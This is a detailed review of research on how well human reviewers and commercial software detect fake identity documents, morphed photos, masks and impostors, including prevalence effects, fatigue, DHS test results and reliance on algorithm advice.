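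The researchers then warned a second group of 42 about morphs, told them to look for signs such as the ghostly outline of another face, and let them answer "morph". This group accepted only 21% of the equal blends as matches. Some participants spotted every equal blend, but others spotted as few as 14%, and several who were excellent at ordinary matching were poor at finding morphs. A reviewer hired for a high matching score may therefore be poor at catching this kind of fraud.

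Training seemed to help further. In *Detecting morphed passport photos* (Robertson, Mungall and colleagues, 2018), 80 visitors to a public event searched sets of ten photographs for altered ones, called morphs. At first they found about half the morphs. After written tips, one group found 71%, and another group that also had 20 practice trials with feedback found 79%. False alarms fell from about a quarter of the genuine photographs to 7% in both groups, so people had become better at the task and weren't just flagging more photographs.

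That improvement appears to have depended on flaws in the images. Kramer and colleagues repeated the experiment with morphs they had retouched in Photoshop to remove the ghostly outlines, as a determined criminal would. They rewrote the tips to suit the new images, advising people to look for unusually smooth skin and odd hair texture. Neither the tips nor the practice helped, and performance stayed close to guessing. On the practice trials, where one of two photographs was always a morph, people chose correctly 51% of the time, compared with 89% in the 2018 experiment.

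The campus experiment tested whether retouched morphs would work in person. People accepted them as photographs of the volunteer 49% of the time, three times as often as they accepted photographs of a lookalike. But a fraudster could not rely on any particular morph, because some fooled everyone who saw them and others fooled nobody. Most morphs looked more like one of the two people than the other.

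Only 15 of the 470 people who saw a morph said anything, unprompted, to suggest that someone had altered the image by computer. After reading the tips, people correctly identified 64% of the morphs, but they also mistook 36% of the volunteers' genuine photographs for morphs. At that rate, a service that refused every photograph its reviewers suspected would turn away more than a third of its honest applicants.

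The participants described so far were mostly students and passers-by. *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022) tested 469 professionals from more than 40 countries, most of them government employees, and 103 students. In the main task, participants compared a suspect photograph with a trusted one, often from an automated border gate, and decided whether the suspect one was a morph. In a second task, given only to the professionals, they saw the suspect photograph alone, as an official handling a first passport application might. Random guessing would score 50% on either task.

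| Group | With a trusted photograph | Suspect photograph alone |
|---|---|---|
| Face comparison experts | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Document examiners in central units | 65.7% | 61.5% |
| Border guards | 64.7% | 55.2% |
| Passport, visa and identity card staff | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Students | 56.9% | not tested |

Face comparison experts did best, and everyone did worse without the trusted photograph. Longer training in comparing faces or examining documents made no reliable difference. However, of the 400 pairs Godage and colleagues list in the main task, 384 contained a morph and only 16 showed two genuine photographs. Participants' individual scores appear to be percentages of the 400 answers. If so, someone who answered "morph" every time would have scored 96%, and the group averages mostly measure how many morphs people caught, with little penalty for false alarms. Part of the experts' lead could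 then come from answering "morph" more readily.

Average scores rose from 57.5% on the first hundred pairs to 69.5% on the last hundred, which Godage and colleagues take as a sign that seeing many examples teaches people to spot morphs. But participants also saw their running score, so some may simply have learned that "morph" was usually the right answer. Godage and colleagues acknowledge that showing the scores may have biased this result.

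On both tasks, the border guards' figures are identical to two decimal places to those for participants in miscellaneous "other" occupations, so one of the two sets may be a copying error. Even if the border guards' figures are correct, they come from only 30 people.

These doubts apply less to the miss rate. Participants who saw a trusted photograph beside the suspect one still accepted between 35% and 39% of the morphs as genuine, depending on how the researchers had prepared the images. Professional identity checkers missed more than a third, even though they knew that morphs were present and had time to zoom in.

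### A mask at two metres

A fraudster can also change their face instead of the photograph. In one well-known case, a young Asian man boarded a flight from Hong Kong to Canada wearing a silicone mask of an elderly white man whose passport he had stolen. He passed several identity checks, and the crew learned of the deception only after another passenger told them he had taken the mask off during the flight.

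*Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar check at the London Science Museum. Fifty-four visitors played passport officer while a man in a realistic silicone mask sat two metres away. When asked whether there was any reason to refuse him entry apart from the photograph, only 13% mentioned a mask. The researchers then explained that he wore a mask half the time to pass as someone else, and asked whether he was wearing one now. Even then, 10% said no while he was still in view.

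Visitors could miss the mask and still reject the passport. Only 8% accepted the passport when it showed a different man who resembled the mask, compared with 82% when it showed the masked man himself. A ready-made mask is therefore little help to a thief with a stolen passport unless it closely resembles the passport's owner. It would work much better with a document that already carried a photograph of the mask.

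The experiment used one mask and no professional officers. It also had no condition in which the man showed his own face, so it could not measure how often people would accuse an ordinary traveller of wearing a mask. Robertson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants had to pick out the one mask from a set of photographs of faces. Thirty per cent of participants missed it, and nearly every real face was mistaken for the mask by at least one person.

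## Why reviewers miss more when fakes are rare, time is short or shifts are long

In standard face-matching tests, half the pairs show two different people. Reviewers at work meet far fewer impostors. McCaffery and Burton (2016), in *Passport checks*, note that Britain's passport authority processed 5.7 million applications in 2013–14 and detected fraud in 0.15% of them. The true share, including undetected fraud, must be higher, but it is surely far below half.

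People tend to miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and some of the earliest work on it concerned baggage screeners searching X-ray images for weapons.

### How rarity turns into misses

A reviewer who has just passed several hundred genuine customers expects the next one to be genuine too. Most of those customers looked a little different from their photographs because they had aged or changed their hair, so the reviewer comes to need a bigger difference before suspecting an impostor. The reviewer now accepts someone who would have looked doubtful if impostors were common. In signal detection terms, the response criterion (c) has moved towards "same person", though the reviewer's sensitivity (d') may not have changed.

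In 2014, Papesh and Goldinger showed people a photograph of a face beside an identity card and asked, with no time limit, whether the two photographs showed the same person. *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching* (Davis, Dray and colleagues, 2021) reports that people missed about 20% of mismatches when they were common and 45% when they were rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* gives different figures for the same study, with the miss rate rising from 25% to nearly 50% as the share of mismatches fell from half to a tenth.

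Papesh and Goldinger tried to reduce the misses by telling people about their mistakes, urging them to deliberate and asking how certain they were. They also let people look at some pairs again, as Papesh recounts in Scientific American's *How Hard Is It to Catch a Fake Passport?* None of this helped much. People had answered faster on the mismatches they missed than on those they caught, which suggests that they stopped looking too soon. But haste alone would not explain why a second look helped so little.

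Later experiments separately measured how readily people accept two photographs as a match (their criterion) and how well they tell matches from mismatches (their sensitivity). Papesh, Heisick and Warner (2018), in *The persistent low-prevalence effect in unfamiliar face-matching*, found that making mismatches rare shifted the criterion but did not change sensitivity. Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, got nearly the same result when both photographs in a pair were taken on the same day. When the photographs were taken at least six months apart, rarity shifted the criterion and also reduced sensitivity. Real documents carry old photographs, so the second result is probably the better guide to identity checks, where reviewers who see few impostors may become both less cautious and less able to spot them.

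### People have to know that fakes are rare

Not every experiment finds the effect. Weatherford and colleagues discuss one by Bindemann, Avetisyan and Blackwell in which people caught a mismatch equally often whether it came after 49 matching pairs or in a series where half the pairs were mismatches. They object that the final mismatch was a much closer lookalike than the earlier ones, so seeing many easy mismatches may not have prepared people for a hard one.

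There is another explanation, which I find in the rest of the evidence too.

Bindemann's participants got no feedback, so they may never have noticed how rare mismatches were. Papesh and colleagues found that rarity affected people's answers only when they were told after each pair whether they had been right. In Weatherford and colleagues' experiments with older photographs, rarity clearly reduced accuracy only in the groups that received feedback. But each group had about nine students, so the experiments could easily have missed a smaller effect.

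People can learn how common mismatches are by being told, as well as through feedback. Davis and colleagues first tested 769 people without telling them how common mismatches would be, and the usual increase in misses when mismatches are rare did not appear. It did appear in a second experiment, in which they told 841 people the true proportion. The two groups differed in ability, which weakens the comparison, but the results fit the idea that expectation drives the effect.

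Working reviewers know that most customers are honest, which inclines them to accept people, and the feedback they get strengthens that tendency. They seldom learn that they accepted an impostor but, as Weatherford and colleagues point out, they often learn when they have wrongly refused someone, because the person produces other identification.

Experience does not seem to protect reviewers either. Davis and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson of security staff, bartenders and other people who check identity documents for a living. In three experiments, the largest with 1,462 participants, both professionals and novices missed more mismatches when these were rare. Bar staff showed the effect too, although they presumably see more borrowed cards than other screeners do. Neither length of experience nor training made a difference. The participants came from online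 panels and reported their own occupations, so some of the professionals may have had less practice than they said.

### What the lean costs in 100,000 checks

If 1 applicant in 1,000 is an impostor, 100,000 checks will include 100 impostors. Reviewers who miss 20% of them will accept 20, and reviewers who miss 45% will accept 45.

But the second group also refuses fewer genuine applicants. As a rough estimate, suppose the reviewers who miss 20% of impostors also refuse 20% of genuine applicants. They then have a d' of 1.68 and no bias toward accepting or refusing (c = 0). If their misses rise to 45% while d' stays the same, c moves to about −0.72 and their false reject rate falls to 6%.

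| Reviewers | Impostors passed (of 100) | Genuine applicants refused (of 99,900) |
|---|---|---|
| No lean | 20 | about 20,000 |
| Lean towards "same person" | 45 | about 6,000 |

If the second group no longer leaned towards accepting applicants, it would stop 25 more impostors but turn away about 14,000 more honest applicants, or 560 for each additional impostor stopped. Some services would accept that, particularly if "refused" only means a second check, but many would not. A reviewer who accepts more readily when fakes are rare may therefore be doing what the service would want.

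The 45% figure may also be too low for this example. It comes from experiments in which a tenth of the pairs were mismatches, a hundred times the rate assumed here. Weatherford and colleagues expect the miss rate to rise as fakes become rarer, but to test that directly, each participant would have to judge thousands of pairs.

### Long sessions

People also miss more mismatches as a long session goes on, even when mismatches stay common. In *The effect of feedback on face matching accuracy*, Alenezi and Bindemann (2013) had 25 students judge 1,000 pairs of faces, half of them mismatches. The students became steadily more likely to answer "same person". By the end they were right on only 51% of mismatches, according to *Face matching in a long task* (Alenezi, Bindemann and colleagues, 2015), though a preprint of the original study gives 41%. The students saw each pair five times, which may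 have made the faces harder to tell apart, but shorter experiments in the same series also found a decline on new faces.

The 2015 study tested two remedies that Britain's Border Force had suggested. In the first experiment, 25 students took a five-minute break after every 200 pairs. Their accuracy on mismatches still fell, from 73% around the first break to 60% around the fourth, while their accuracy on matching pairs stayed between 84% and 88%. They did no better than students who had worked without the breaks. In the second experiment, moving people to another room did not stop the decline either.

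This decline involved a loss of ability as well as a change in caution. Between the first break and the fourth, average d' fell from 1.89 to 1.58 and c moved from −0.23 to −0.46. On those averages, the stronger lean toward accepting accounts for somewhat more than half of the extra misses, and weaker discrimination accounts for the rest. Telling tired reviewers to be more suspicious would therefore catch some of the missed impostors, but the reviewers would make more false rejects than they would have when fresh.

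At the students' pace, 1,000 pairs would take roughly an hour, far less than a shift. On the other hand, reviewers at work do other things between comparisons, and students in a laboratory have little reason to stay careful through 1,000 pairs. Rotating reviewers between tasks is a reasonable guess, but neither experiment tested a longer rest or a change to different work.

### Time pressure

Without a time limit, people take five or six seconds on average to compare two faces, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. In one experiment the paper describes, accuracy was near 90% whether people saw the faces for two seconds or for as long as they liked, but fell to about 60% when they saw them for only a fifth of a second.

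Harder photographs need more time. *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* describes an experiment modelled on passport control, with rare mismatches and student card photographs at least three months old. The target time per pair varied in steps between ten seconds and two, and a display showed participants their average speed and how many pairs remained. Accuracy was significantly lower at two seconds than at eight or ten. Even professional facial examiners do worse with two seconds than with thirty.

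Reported targets at passport control allow 40 to 70 seconds per traveller, but the officer has to examine the document and deal with the traveller in that time, and may spend only a few seconds on the face. A service that sets a target for the whole check should find out how much of that time reviewers spend comparing the face with the photo.

### Distracting details on the document

Reviewers often check a name and date of birth along with the face, and the two tasks interfere. McCaffery and Burton showed 80 British adults pairs of faces, some on their own and some with one face in a passport page. For the passport pages, they also had to say whether the personal details were right. Some pages had a forename of the wrong sex, an impossible date such as 30 February, or a birth year that was wrong by more than 20 years.

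The passport page made people more likely to answer "same person". They missed more mismatches and recognised more true matches, with no reliable change in overall accuracy. This happened whether the printed details were right or wrong, so the page itself seems to have been enough to cause the shift. A remote service could crop out the portrait and show it beside the selfie, but on this evidence reviewers would miss fewer mismatches and wrongly reject more true matches.

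People also missed more than half of the errors in the details, even though they knew to expect some. When the faces did not match, they were more likely to report errors in correct details. Software can compare dates and check digits without being influenced by the face, so there is a good case for leaving that work to software.

### Feedback and planted fakes

How much feedback helps reviewers depends on the mix of cases they check. Alenezi and Bindemann ran three experiments in which half of the pairs were mismatches, and told some students after each answer whether it was right. In the first experiment, these students stayed about 90% accurate, even after the feedback stopped and on faces they had not seen before, while students without feedback missed more and more mismatches. The results of the other two experiments were similar but less clear. Feedback never raised accuracy above its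 starting level, and a summary score at the end of each block did not prevent the decline.

When mismatches were rare, the same kind of feedback strengthened the lean toward accepting in experiments by Weatherford and colleagues. This is because, if 1 applicant in 1,000 is an impostor, a reviewer who accepts everybody will be told "correct" 999 times out of 1,000.

Planting known fakes in the queue would make reviewers meet them more often, but a version of this had little effect in three experiments by Papesh and colleagues. They inserted a block of frequent mismatches partway through a long series in which mismatches were otherwise rare. Only one experiment, which used a block of 18 pairs, reduced people's bias towards answering "same person". The reduction was slight, and the bias was strong again by the last quarter of the series.

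Planting fakes continuously might work better, but it would take a lot of them. In the example of 100,000 checks, a service would have to add about 11,000 fakes to bring the share up to 10%, and people in the laboratory still missed nearly half of the mismatches at that rate. Reaching 50% would double the workload. Even if reviewers then missed fewer fakes, much of the improvement would come from greater caution, so they would also reject more honest applicants. It is unclear how the rarity of fakes affects reviewers who also see advice from an AI system.

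Planted fakes are more useful for measurement, because a service can count how many a reviewer passes. With 200 planted fakes, spread over several months and indistinguishable from ordinary cases, it could estimate a reviewer's miss rate to within about seven percentage points. It would also need the reviewer's false reject rate.

Directing reviewers' attention to particular facial features may improve the judgement itself. In the first experiment by Davis and colleagues, people who concentrated on three features inside the face, with the whole photograph still in view, were more accurate whether mismatches were rare or common. An earlier method required people to rate eleven features before answering, which Davis and colleagues considered too slow for routine checks.

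## How accurate automated document and face checks are

Face matching software applies the same match threshold to every applicant, so its error rates don't change when fakes are rare or shifts are long, conditions that make human reviewers miss a larger share of fakes. How much a reviewer can add depends on how many errors the software makes, which differs greatly between documents and faces.

### How the software decides

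Document validation software finds the card in the photograph and identifies its type and design, such as a particular version of the Maryland driving licence. It then checks whether the position of each field, the typeface and the background printing match what a genuine card of that design should have. It also compares the printed details with any machine-readable copy, such as the barcode on the back of an American licence. This reveals a mismatch if a forger changes the birth date on the front but not in the barcode. If the forger changes both, the software has to find a flaw in the printing instead.

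These document checks need a good reference for every design in circulation, whereas the same face-matching program works on any document with a photograph. It uses a neural network to convert each face into a list of numbers. The network has learned from many examples to produce similar lists for two images of the same person, and the similarity score measures how close the lists are.

Someone must choose a match threshold before the score can be used to accept or reject a pair of images. To set it, a tester compares many pairs of images of different people, ranks the scores and picks the score that only the target share of pairs reaches. If the target is 1 false accept in 10,000 comparisons and the tester runs a million, the threshold is the hundredth-highest score. The tester then uses that threshold to measure the false reject rate on pairs that show the same person.

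How reliable a threshold is depends on the comparisons used to set it. Two people picked at random often differ in age, sex or race, which makes them easy to tell apart, so NIST advises pairing people of similar age, sex and ethnicity. A threshold chosen using sharp portraits may also give a different error rate on phone pictures of scratched licences. In a US government test in 2023–24, 6 of 16 systems accepted more than 1 in 10,000 random impostors, and vendors found it hard to hit a target rate, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*.

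### Document validation in the government's tests

The most useful public figures on document software come from the Remote Identity Validation Rally. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran it at the Maryland Test Facility in 2025 and published results in 2026. DHS tested seven commercial systems on smartphone images of genuine state identity documents and of fakes that DHS's forensic laboratory helped supply.

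DHS set a minimum standard, which it calls a "threshold" (unrelated to the match threshold), and a stricter goal for each kind of error. The minimum for documents was an error rate of 10%, according to *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification*, an account by Microblink, one of the vendors. A system could therefore accept nearly one in ten fake documents and still qualify.

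Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven systems passed too many fakes and four refused too many genuine documents. Only one system, labelled DVS 6, met both minimums. DVS 6 must be Microblink's, since the company says it was the only vendor below 10% on every measure. The table applies three systems' rates to the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, here with 100 fake documents among them.

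| System | False accept rate | False reject rate | Fakes passed (of 100) | Genuine documents refused (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVS 6 | 0.88% | 3.15% | 1 | 312 |
| DVS 5 | 13.8% | 0.6% | 14 | 59 |
| DVS 4 | over 10% | over 97% | over 10 | over 9,600 |

DVS 4 rejected almost everyone but still passed more than a tenth of the fakes. A fake was at least three times as likely to pass as a genuine licence, which is worse than guessing. Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) says that nearly half the systems did no better than chance. Microblink has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is clearly true of DVS 4.

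DVS 6 separates fakes from genuine documents better than DVS 5, with a d' of about 4.2 against 3.6. But at the settings tested, DVS 5 would refuse about 250 fewer honest people in this example and pass 13 more fakes, so a service that loses little from each fraud might prefer it. The vendor of DVS 5 appears to be Incode, because Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that Incode has the same error rates and also claimed success in the rally.

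One other system, DVS 3, accepted just under 5.7% of fakes, but it rejected too many genuine documents and was the only system that failed to meet the minimum standard for technical failures.

Accounts of the sample conflict. Biometric Update describes documents from Maryland and California, while Microblink describes more than 2,000 documents from 24 states (or 23 states and the District of Columbia). Biometric Update may have taken the two states from the rally's face matching test, which used cards from only two states, according to *Shufti Recognised As A Top Performer in DHS RIVR 2025* (Fayyaz, 2026). The difference matters because software that does well on two familiar designs may do badly on those from the other 48 states.

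DVS 6's miss rate of 0.88% could come from as few as 113 fakes, one of which got through. With a sample that small, the true rate could be nearly 5%. DVS 6 would still be well ahead of the others, but a service can't count on it missing fewer than 1 fake in 100.

It is hard to tell whether document software is improving. An earlier round in 2023–24, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, tested 12 systems on 1,000 genuine cards and 1,000 fakes. DHS did not release detailed results, but Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that accuracy depended on the state that issued the card and the phone used to photograph it. DHS recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%, and NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* adopted that figure.

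### Matching a selfie to the card

The rally's face matching test used 1,632 volunteers and three smartphone models. Each of the 16 systems tested compared a selfie with the photograph on a genuine state identity card. *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*, by Paravision, which sells one of the systems, lists the standards DHS applied.

| Measure | Minimum | Goal |
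|---|---|---|
| Selfies the software could not process | 5% | 1% |
| Card images the software could not process | 5% | 1% |
| False reject rate | 5% | 1% |
| False accept rate, random impostors | 0.05% | 0.01% |

The minimum for false accepts was 200 times stricter than the one for documents, and the systems still did better than the document systems. Ten of the 16 met every minimum, and five met every goal. DHS judged each system's false rejects and processing failures on its worst combination of issuing state and phone, so typical performance was better than the scores suggest. This also meant that a single failure could decide whether a system met a goal. Paravision's worst combination for processing cards had 298 test cases, so two failures would meet the 1% goal and three would miss it.

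The five leaders rarely accepted a random impostor. In nearly 8 million comparisons between different people, Paravision's software made 26 false matches, and the other four made between 60 and 146. These comparisons reuse the same 1,632 people, so they are weaker evidence than 8 million separate impostors would be, but all five false match rates are far below the goal of 1 in 10,000.

Random impostors are an easy test, since real thieves can choose lookalikes, so DHS also paired volunteers of similar age, sex and race. The median system made about 11 times as many false accepts on these pairs as on random pairs, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, and only 7 of the 16 systems kept them to an acceptable level. Shufti, one of the five leaders, reports 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or 0.02%. That is twice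 the goal for random impostors but far below the 14% of false photographs that the Sydney passport officers accepted.

That comparison somewhat overstates the software's advantage. The Sydney researchers picked out lookalikes by eye, while DHS matched people only on age, sex and race, and many 40-year-old men of the same race look nothing alike. The rally's results on genuine cards also don't cover morphs. But only a very large correction would close a gap of several hundredfold.

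However, three of the 16 systems rejected more than half of the genuine users, perhaps because of how the vendors had configured them or how the systems processed the images. Even if face recognition now generally beats people, a buyer could still choose a system that performs this badly.

Results were similarly split in the earlier demonstration. Biometric Update's *HyperVerge only selfie biometrics provider to meet all RIVTD Track 2 benchmarks* reports that 10 of 16 entrants were viable on every measure. The median system rejected only about 0.2% of genuine users, but the worst failed to match anyone to their card. Of all errors, 55% occurred before any comparison, when the software could not extract a usable face from the card image.

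### Errors add up along the chain

A remote service usually runs a third program to check that the selfie shows a live person and not a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026) describes this as one of the three core parts of a remote check, alongside document validation and face recognition.

In 2023–24, DHS tried more than 1,200 such attacks on 21 of these programs. Four stopped every attack, and the median program missed 2% of screens and printouts, though one missed 88%. Genuine users had more trouble with the active programs, most of which use video. The median active program accepted 85% of genuine users, and errors were about twice as common among people aged 46 and over (20%) as among younger adults (9%). Passive programs work with an ordinary selfie, and the median one rejected no genuine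 users.

A genuine user has to pass all three programs, so if each accepts 90% of genuine users and their errors are unrelated, only 73% will pass the whole check. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) reports that DHS evaluated 3,024 combinations of products from the three groups, and that the median combination accepted 46% of genuine users. Fewer than 1% of the combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. SAIC is a contractor that sells testing services, so it benefits when buyers distrust untested products. But the head of the department's biometrics centre also reported poor results, saying that only 5% of the combinations accepted at least 90% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*.

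A combination of three median products doesn't represent a typical identity service, because services don't choose components at random and vendors tune their own components to work together. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) is closer to what customers encounter. It tested five commercial products on people who photographed their own cards and faces with their own phones. According to SAIC, the median product accepted 85% of genuine users, so about one in seven failed.

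If a service refuses 15% of its 9,900 honest applicants, a person reviewing the refusals will see about 1,485 honest applicants and at most 100 fraudulent ones. Most of the reviewer's work would then be correcting wrongful refusals, and a reviewer who trusted the software's refusals would correct few of them.

### Fakes the software has not seen before

The rally's error rates apply only to the kinds of fake that DHS used. Software may do worse on a new printing method or a digital edit. It is hard to say how much worse, because Das and colleagues find that researchers test physical fakes and digitally altered images separately, with no common framework. Studies of physical fakes most often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the false accept and false reject rates are the same. A service would rarely choose that setting, so studies are more useful when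 they fix the false accept rate at 10%, 5% or 1% and report how many genuine documents the software then refuses.

Competitions help compare systems because they test every entrant on the same images. Biometric Update reports that a competition on detecting fake presentations of identity cards, held at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics, found that such fakes remain a challenge. Incode won the part on generalising to varied attacks, but in the rally its software apparently accepted about one fake in seven. The two tests used different fakes, and success against one collection is weak evidence of success against another.

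DHS has made later rounds harder. Newsroom America reported that in September 2026 it opened applications for tests of document validation, selfie matching and attack detection, along with an exchange of deepfake data. *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) describes tougher datasets for this second rally and a plan to name the vendors in the third. Buyers could then look up a product directly instead of inferring its identity from press releases.

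### Which errors a person could see

Reviewers have far more errors to correct in document validation than in face matching. If 1% of applicants presented a fake document, DVS 6 would pass about one fake for every 11,000 applicants, and DVS 5 one for every 725. If 1% were instead impostors of similar age, sex and race to the card's owner, software with Shufti's reported error rate would pass one impostor for every 500,000 applicants. A reviewer checking applicants accepted by this software might never see an impostor, and would wrongly reject many genuine applicants.

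People may not be able to correct the software's errors, even when there are more of them to correct. A fake that passes document validation has already passed a comparison of its layout, printing and data, and a remote reviewer sees the same picture as the software. The untrained public did poorly at judging banknotes from photographs. A specialist with a sharp image might find flaws in the fine printing that a program had missed, but there are no public figures from Frontex's exercise on whether officers and machines miss the same fakes.

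Human review looks more promising for wrongly refused documents. If the software refused a licence because of glare, or because it lacked a reference for a new design, a trained reviewer with the right reference image could often see that nothing was wrong. This is an inference from how the software works, since DHS did not have people review the refusals. With DVS 4, the reviewer would also have to examine nearly every applicant, so the software would be of little use.

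In face checks, the easiest errors for human reviewers to fix are those where the software never made a comparison, because a person can usually see the portrait on a card even when the program has failed to crop it. False matches are harder to catch, because the software accepts only pairs it scores as very alike, and many of those will look alike to a person too.

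## How seeing the machine's answer changes a reviewer's judgement

Reviewers often know what the software decided before they compare the faces themselves. For example, staff who supervise passport e-gates watch a screen that shows how closely each traveller matches the passport photograph (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018, *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*). Seeing the software's answer can lead reviewers to accept it when it is wrong, which researchers call over-reliance, or to override it when it is right. Telling reviewers to trust the software less will probably reduce over-reliance but cause more wrongful overrides, so a service has to count both kinds of mistake.

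### Invented answers

Fysh and Bindemann showed students 210 pairs of photographs, only 15 of which were mismatches. Each pair was labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved". The researchers chose the labels themselves, without using any software, so that 60% were right, 20% wrong and 20% unresolved. They told one group of 30 to ignore the labels and another to check them carefully. A third group also had to check the labels, but saw no wrong ones for the first two-thirds of the session. The table shows how much accuracy fell when a label was wrong instead of right.

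| Group | Same-person pairs | Different-person pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | 9 points | 8 points |
| Check the labels | 18 points | 22 points |
| Check the labels, after a long run without wrong ones | 25 points | 39 points |

Even people who tried to ignore the labels did not fully succeed. People checking the labels spotted 70% of mismatches labelled "different" but only 48% of those labelled "same". They also wrongly rejected 15% of the correct "same" labels.

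The 39-point fall is a rough estimate because each student in that group saw only one wrongly labelled mismatch. The result is still worrying, because good face recognition software is right for much longer stretches than the labels in this study were, which gives reviewers more reason to trust it.

A label may draw attention away from the faces, which would reduce people's sensitivity (d'). Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this on paper with 12 difficult pairs, again using invented answers. They analysed the responses of 343 volunteers, who accepted 25% of the mismatches labelled "same person", 17% of those labelled "different people" and 19% of those with no label.

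Sensitivity did not reliably change, but the response criterion (c) fell from 0.27 when the answer shown was "different people" to 0.05 when it was "same person". The volunteers could still see the differences between the faces, but they needed less similarity to call a pair a match when they had been shown "same person". It made no difference whether Howard and colleagues attributed the answers to a computer or to another person, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement than the computer's.

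Whether this influence is harmful depends partly on how often the software is right. In that experiment the labels were right only half the time, so following them could not improve accuracy. If software is right 93% of the time, its answer will usually move a reviewer towards the correct decision. The influence seems to be stronger when faces are hard to judge. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* reports that a fictional algorithm's answers had more effect when surgical masks covered part of the faces.

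### Real answers from imperfect software

Real face recognition software tends to fail on particular pairs of faces, which may be difficult for people too, whereas invented answers are wrong at random. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which Eesha Kokje and three colleagues published in January 2026, reports three preregistered experiments that used the real answers of FaceNet, a freely available face recognition program. FaceNet was right on 92.9% of the pairs, which showed white or Arab men. Eleven of its 14 errors were on the Arab faces.

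In the first experiment, 94 people recruited from universities judged four blocks of 48 pairs. One block came without advice. In the other three, participants saw answers from the same program, FaceNet, but read in one block that it was 95% accurate, in another that it was 70% accurate, and in the third that its accuracy was unknown.

| Accuracy that participants read | Increase in the odds of a right answer, compared with no advice | Participants who beat the software (of 94) |
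|---|---|---|
| No advice shown | – | 30 |
| 95% | 34% | 30 |
| 70% | 19% | 31 |
| Unknown | 36% | 40 |

Advice helped people, though in the 70% block the improvement was too small to be certain of. The three blocks with advice did not reliably differ, so quoting a high accuracy figure to reviewers has no clear benefit over quoting none. Quoting a low figure may lead them to reject good advice.

On average, the participants did not beat the software in any block. Some individuals did, but their number is less impressive given that 30 people beat it without seeing its answers. FaceNet made only three or four errors per block, so anyone who made two would have beaten it. Some of these people were probably very good at matching faces and others lucky.

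Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, had earlier compared software whose actual accuracy differed. They used the answers of a real neural network but added errors, because the network had made none on their test. Compared with working without advice, participants did better with highly accurate software and about the same with less accurate software. Participants relied more on the better software even if nobody had told them how accurate it was, so they must have formed some idea of its quality from its answers. They still followed many of its errors and overrode many of its correct decisions.

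### How much harm a wrong answer does

In Kokje's first experiment, participants did about 19% better when FaceNet was right than when it was wrong. Over-reliance explains only part of that gap, because the pairs that FaceNet got wrong were also harder for people. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with the same program, in which participants answered before seeing any advice. In those answers, they were wrong on 26% of the pairs that FaceNet misjudged and 11% of the rest.

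In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) isolated the effect of a wrong answer by testing the same pairs with and without it. Their study used 160 people and simulated software that was right 95% of the time. On the pairs the software got wrong, people without its advice were right about 78% of the time, while others who saw its answer were right about 56% of the time. The wrong answer therefore misled people on roughly one in five of these pairs.

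### Showing a similarity score

A score could warn reviewers when the software is more likely to be wrong. Most of FaceNet's errors had scores close to its match threshold, so a reviewer who saw a score just above it would have good reason to look more closely.

In the third of the January experiments, 75 people saw either FaceNet's answer alone or the answer with a similarity percentage. The percentage raised scores by only about 1%, and all of the improvement came from pairs on which FaceNet was right. It also made participants more certain of their decisions, so a service that displays it could make reviewers more confident in the software's mistakes. Participants may not have known how to use a percentage given without an explanation.

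Showing reviewers the score instead of the answer has worked somewhat better. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* compared the two using the unaltered output of a system that made no errors on the test. Accuracy was the same either way, but people who saw only "match" or "mismatch" leaned more towards accepting and were overconfident on difficult pairs. Copying the software would have given participants a perfect score, but none of them got one, even though they knew it had been over 99.9% accurate on similar tests. Every mistake they made after seeing its answer therefore came from either overriding a correct answer or keeping their own wrong one.

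### When mismatches are rare

It would be useful to know whether seeing software's answers stops reviewers from missing more impostors when impostors are rare. The second January experiment gave 78 people advice on blocks of pairs in which half, a tenth or a twentieth were mismatches. Overall accuracy did not reliably change, but people were more inclined to answer "same person" in the two blocks where mismatches were rare.

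The experiment is a weak test of what happens when software passes an impostor. Each of those two blocks contained only one mismatch that FaceNet had wrongly classified as a match, so the result depends heavily on how alike those faces were. The participants also received no feedback and, unlike working reviewers, did not know that mismatches would be rare, which may have hidden the usual rise in misses.

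### Helping the person and helping the software

Most of these experiments support only the claim that people do better with the software's answer than without it. A service that already has the software needs evidence that people and the software together do better than the software alone.

| Experiment | Software | People alone | People with advice | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and colleagues, earlier data | Simulated | 75.8% | 85.0% | 97.6% |
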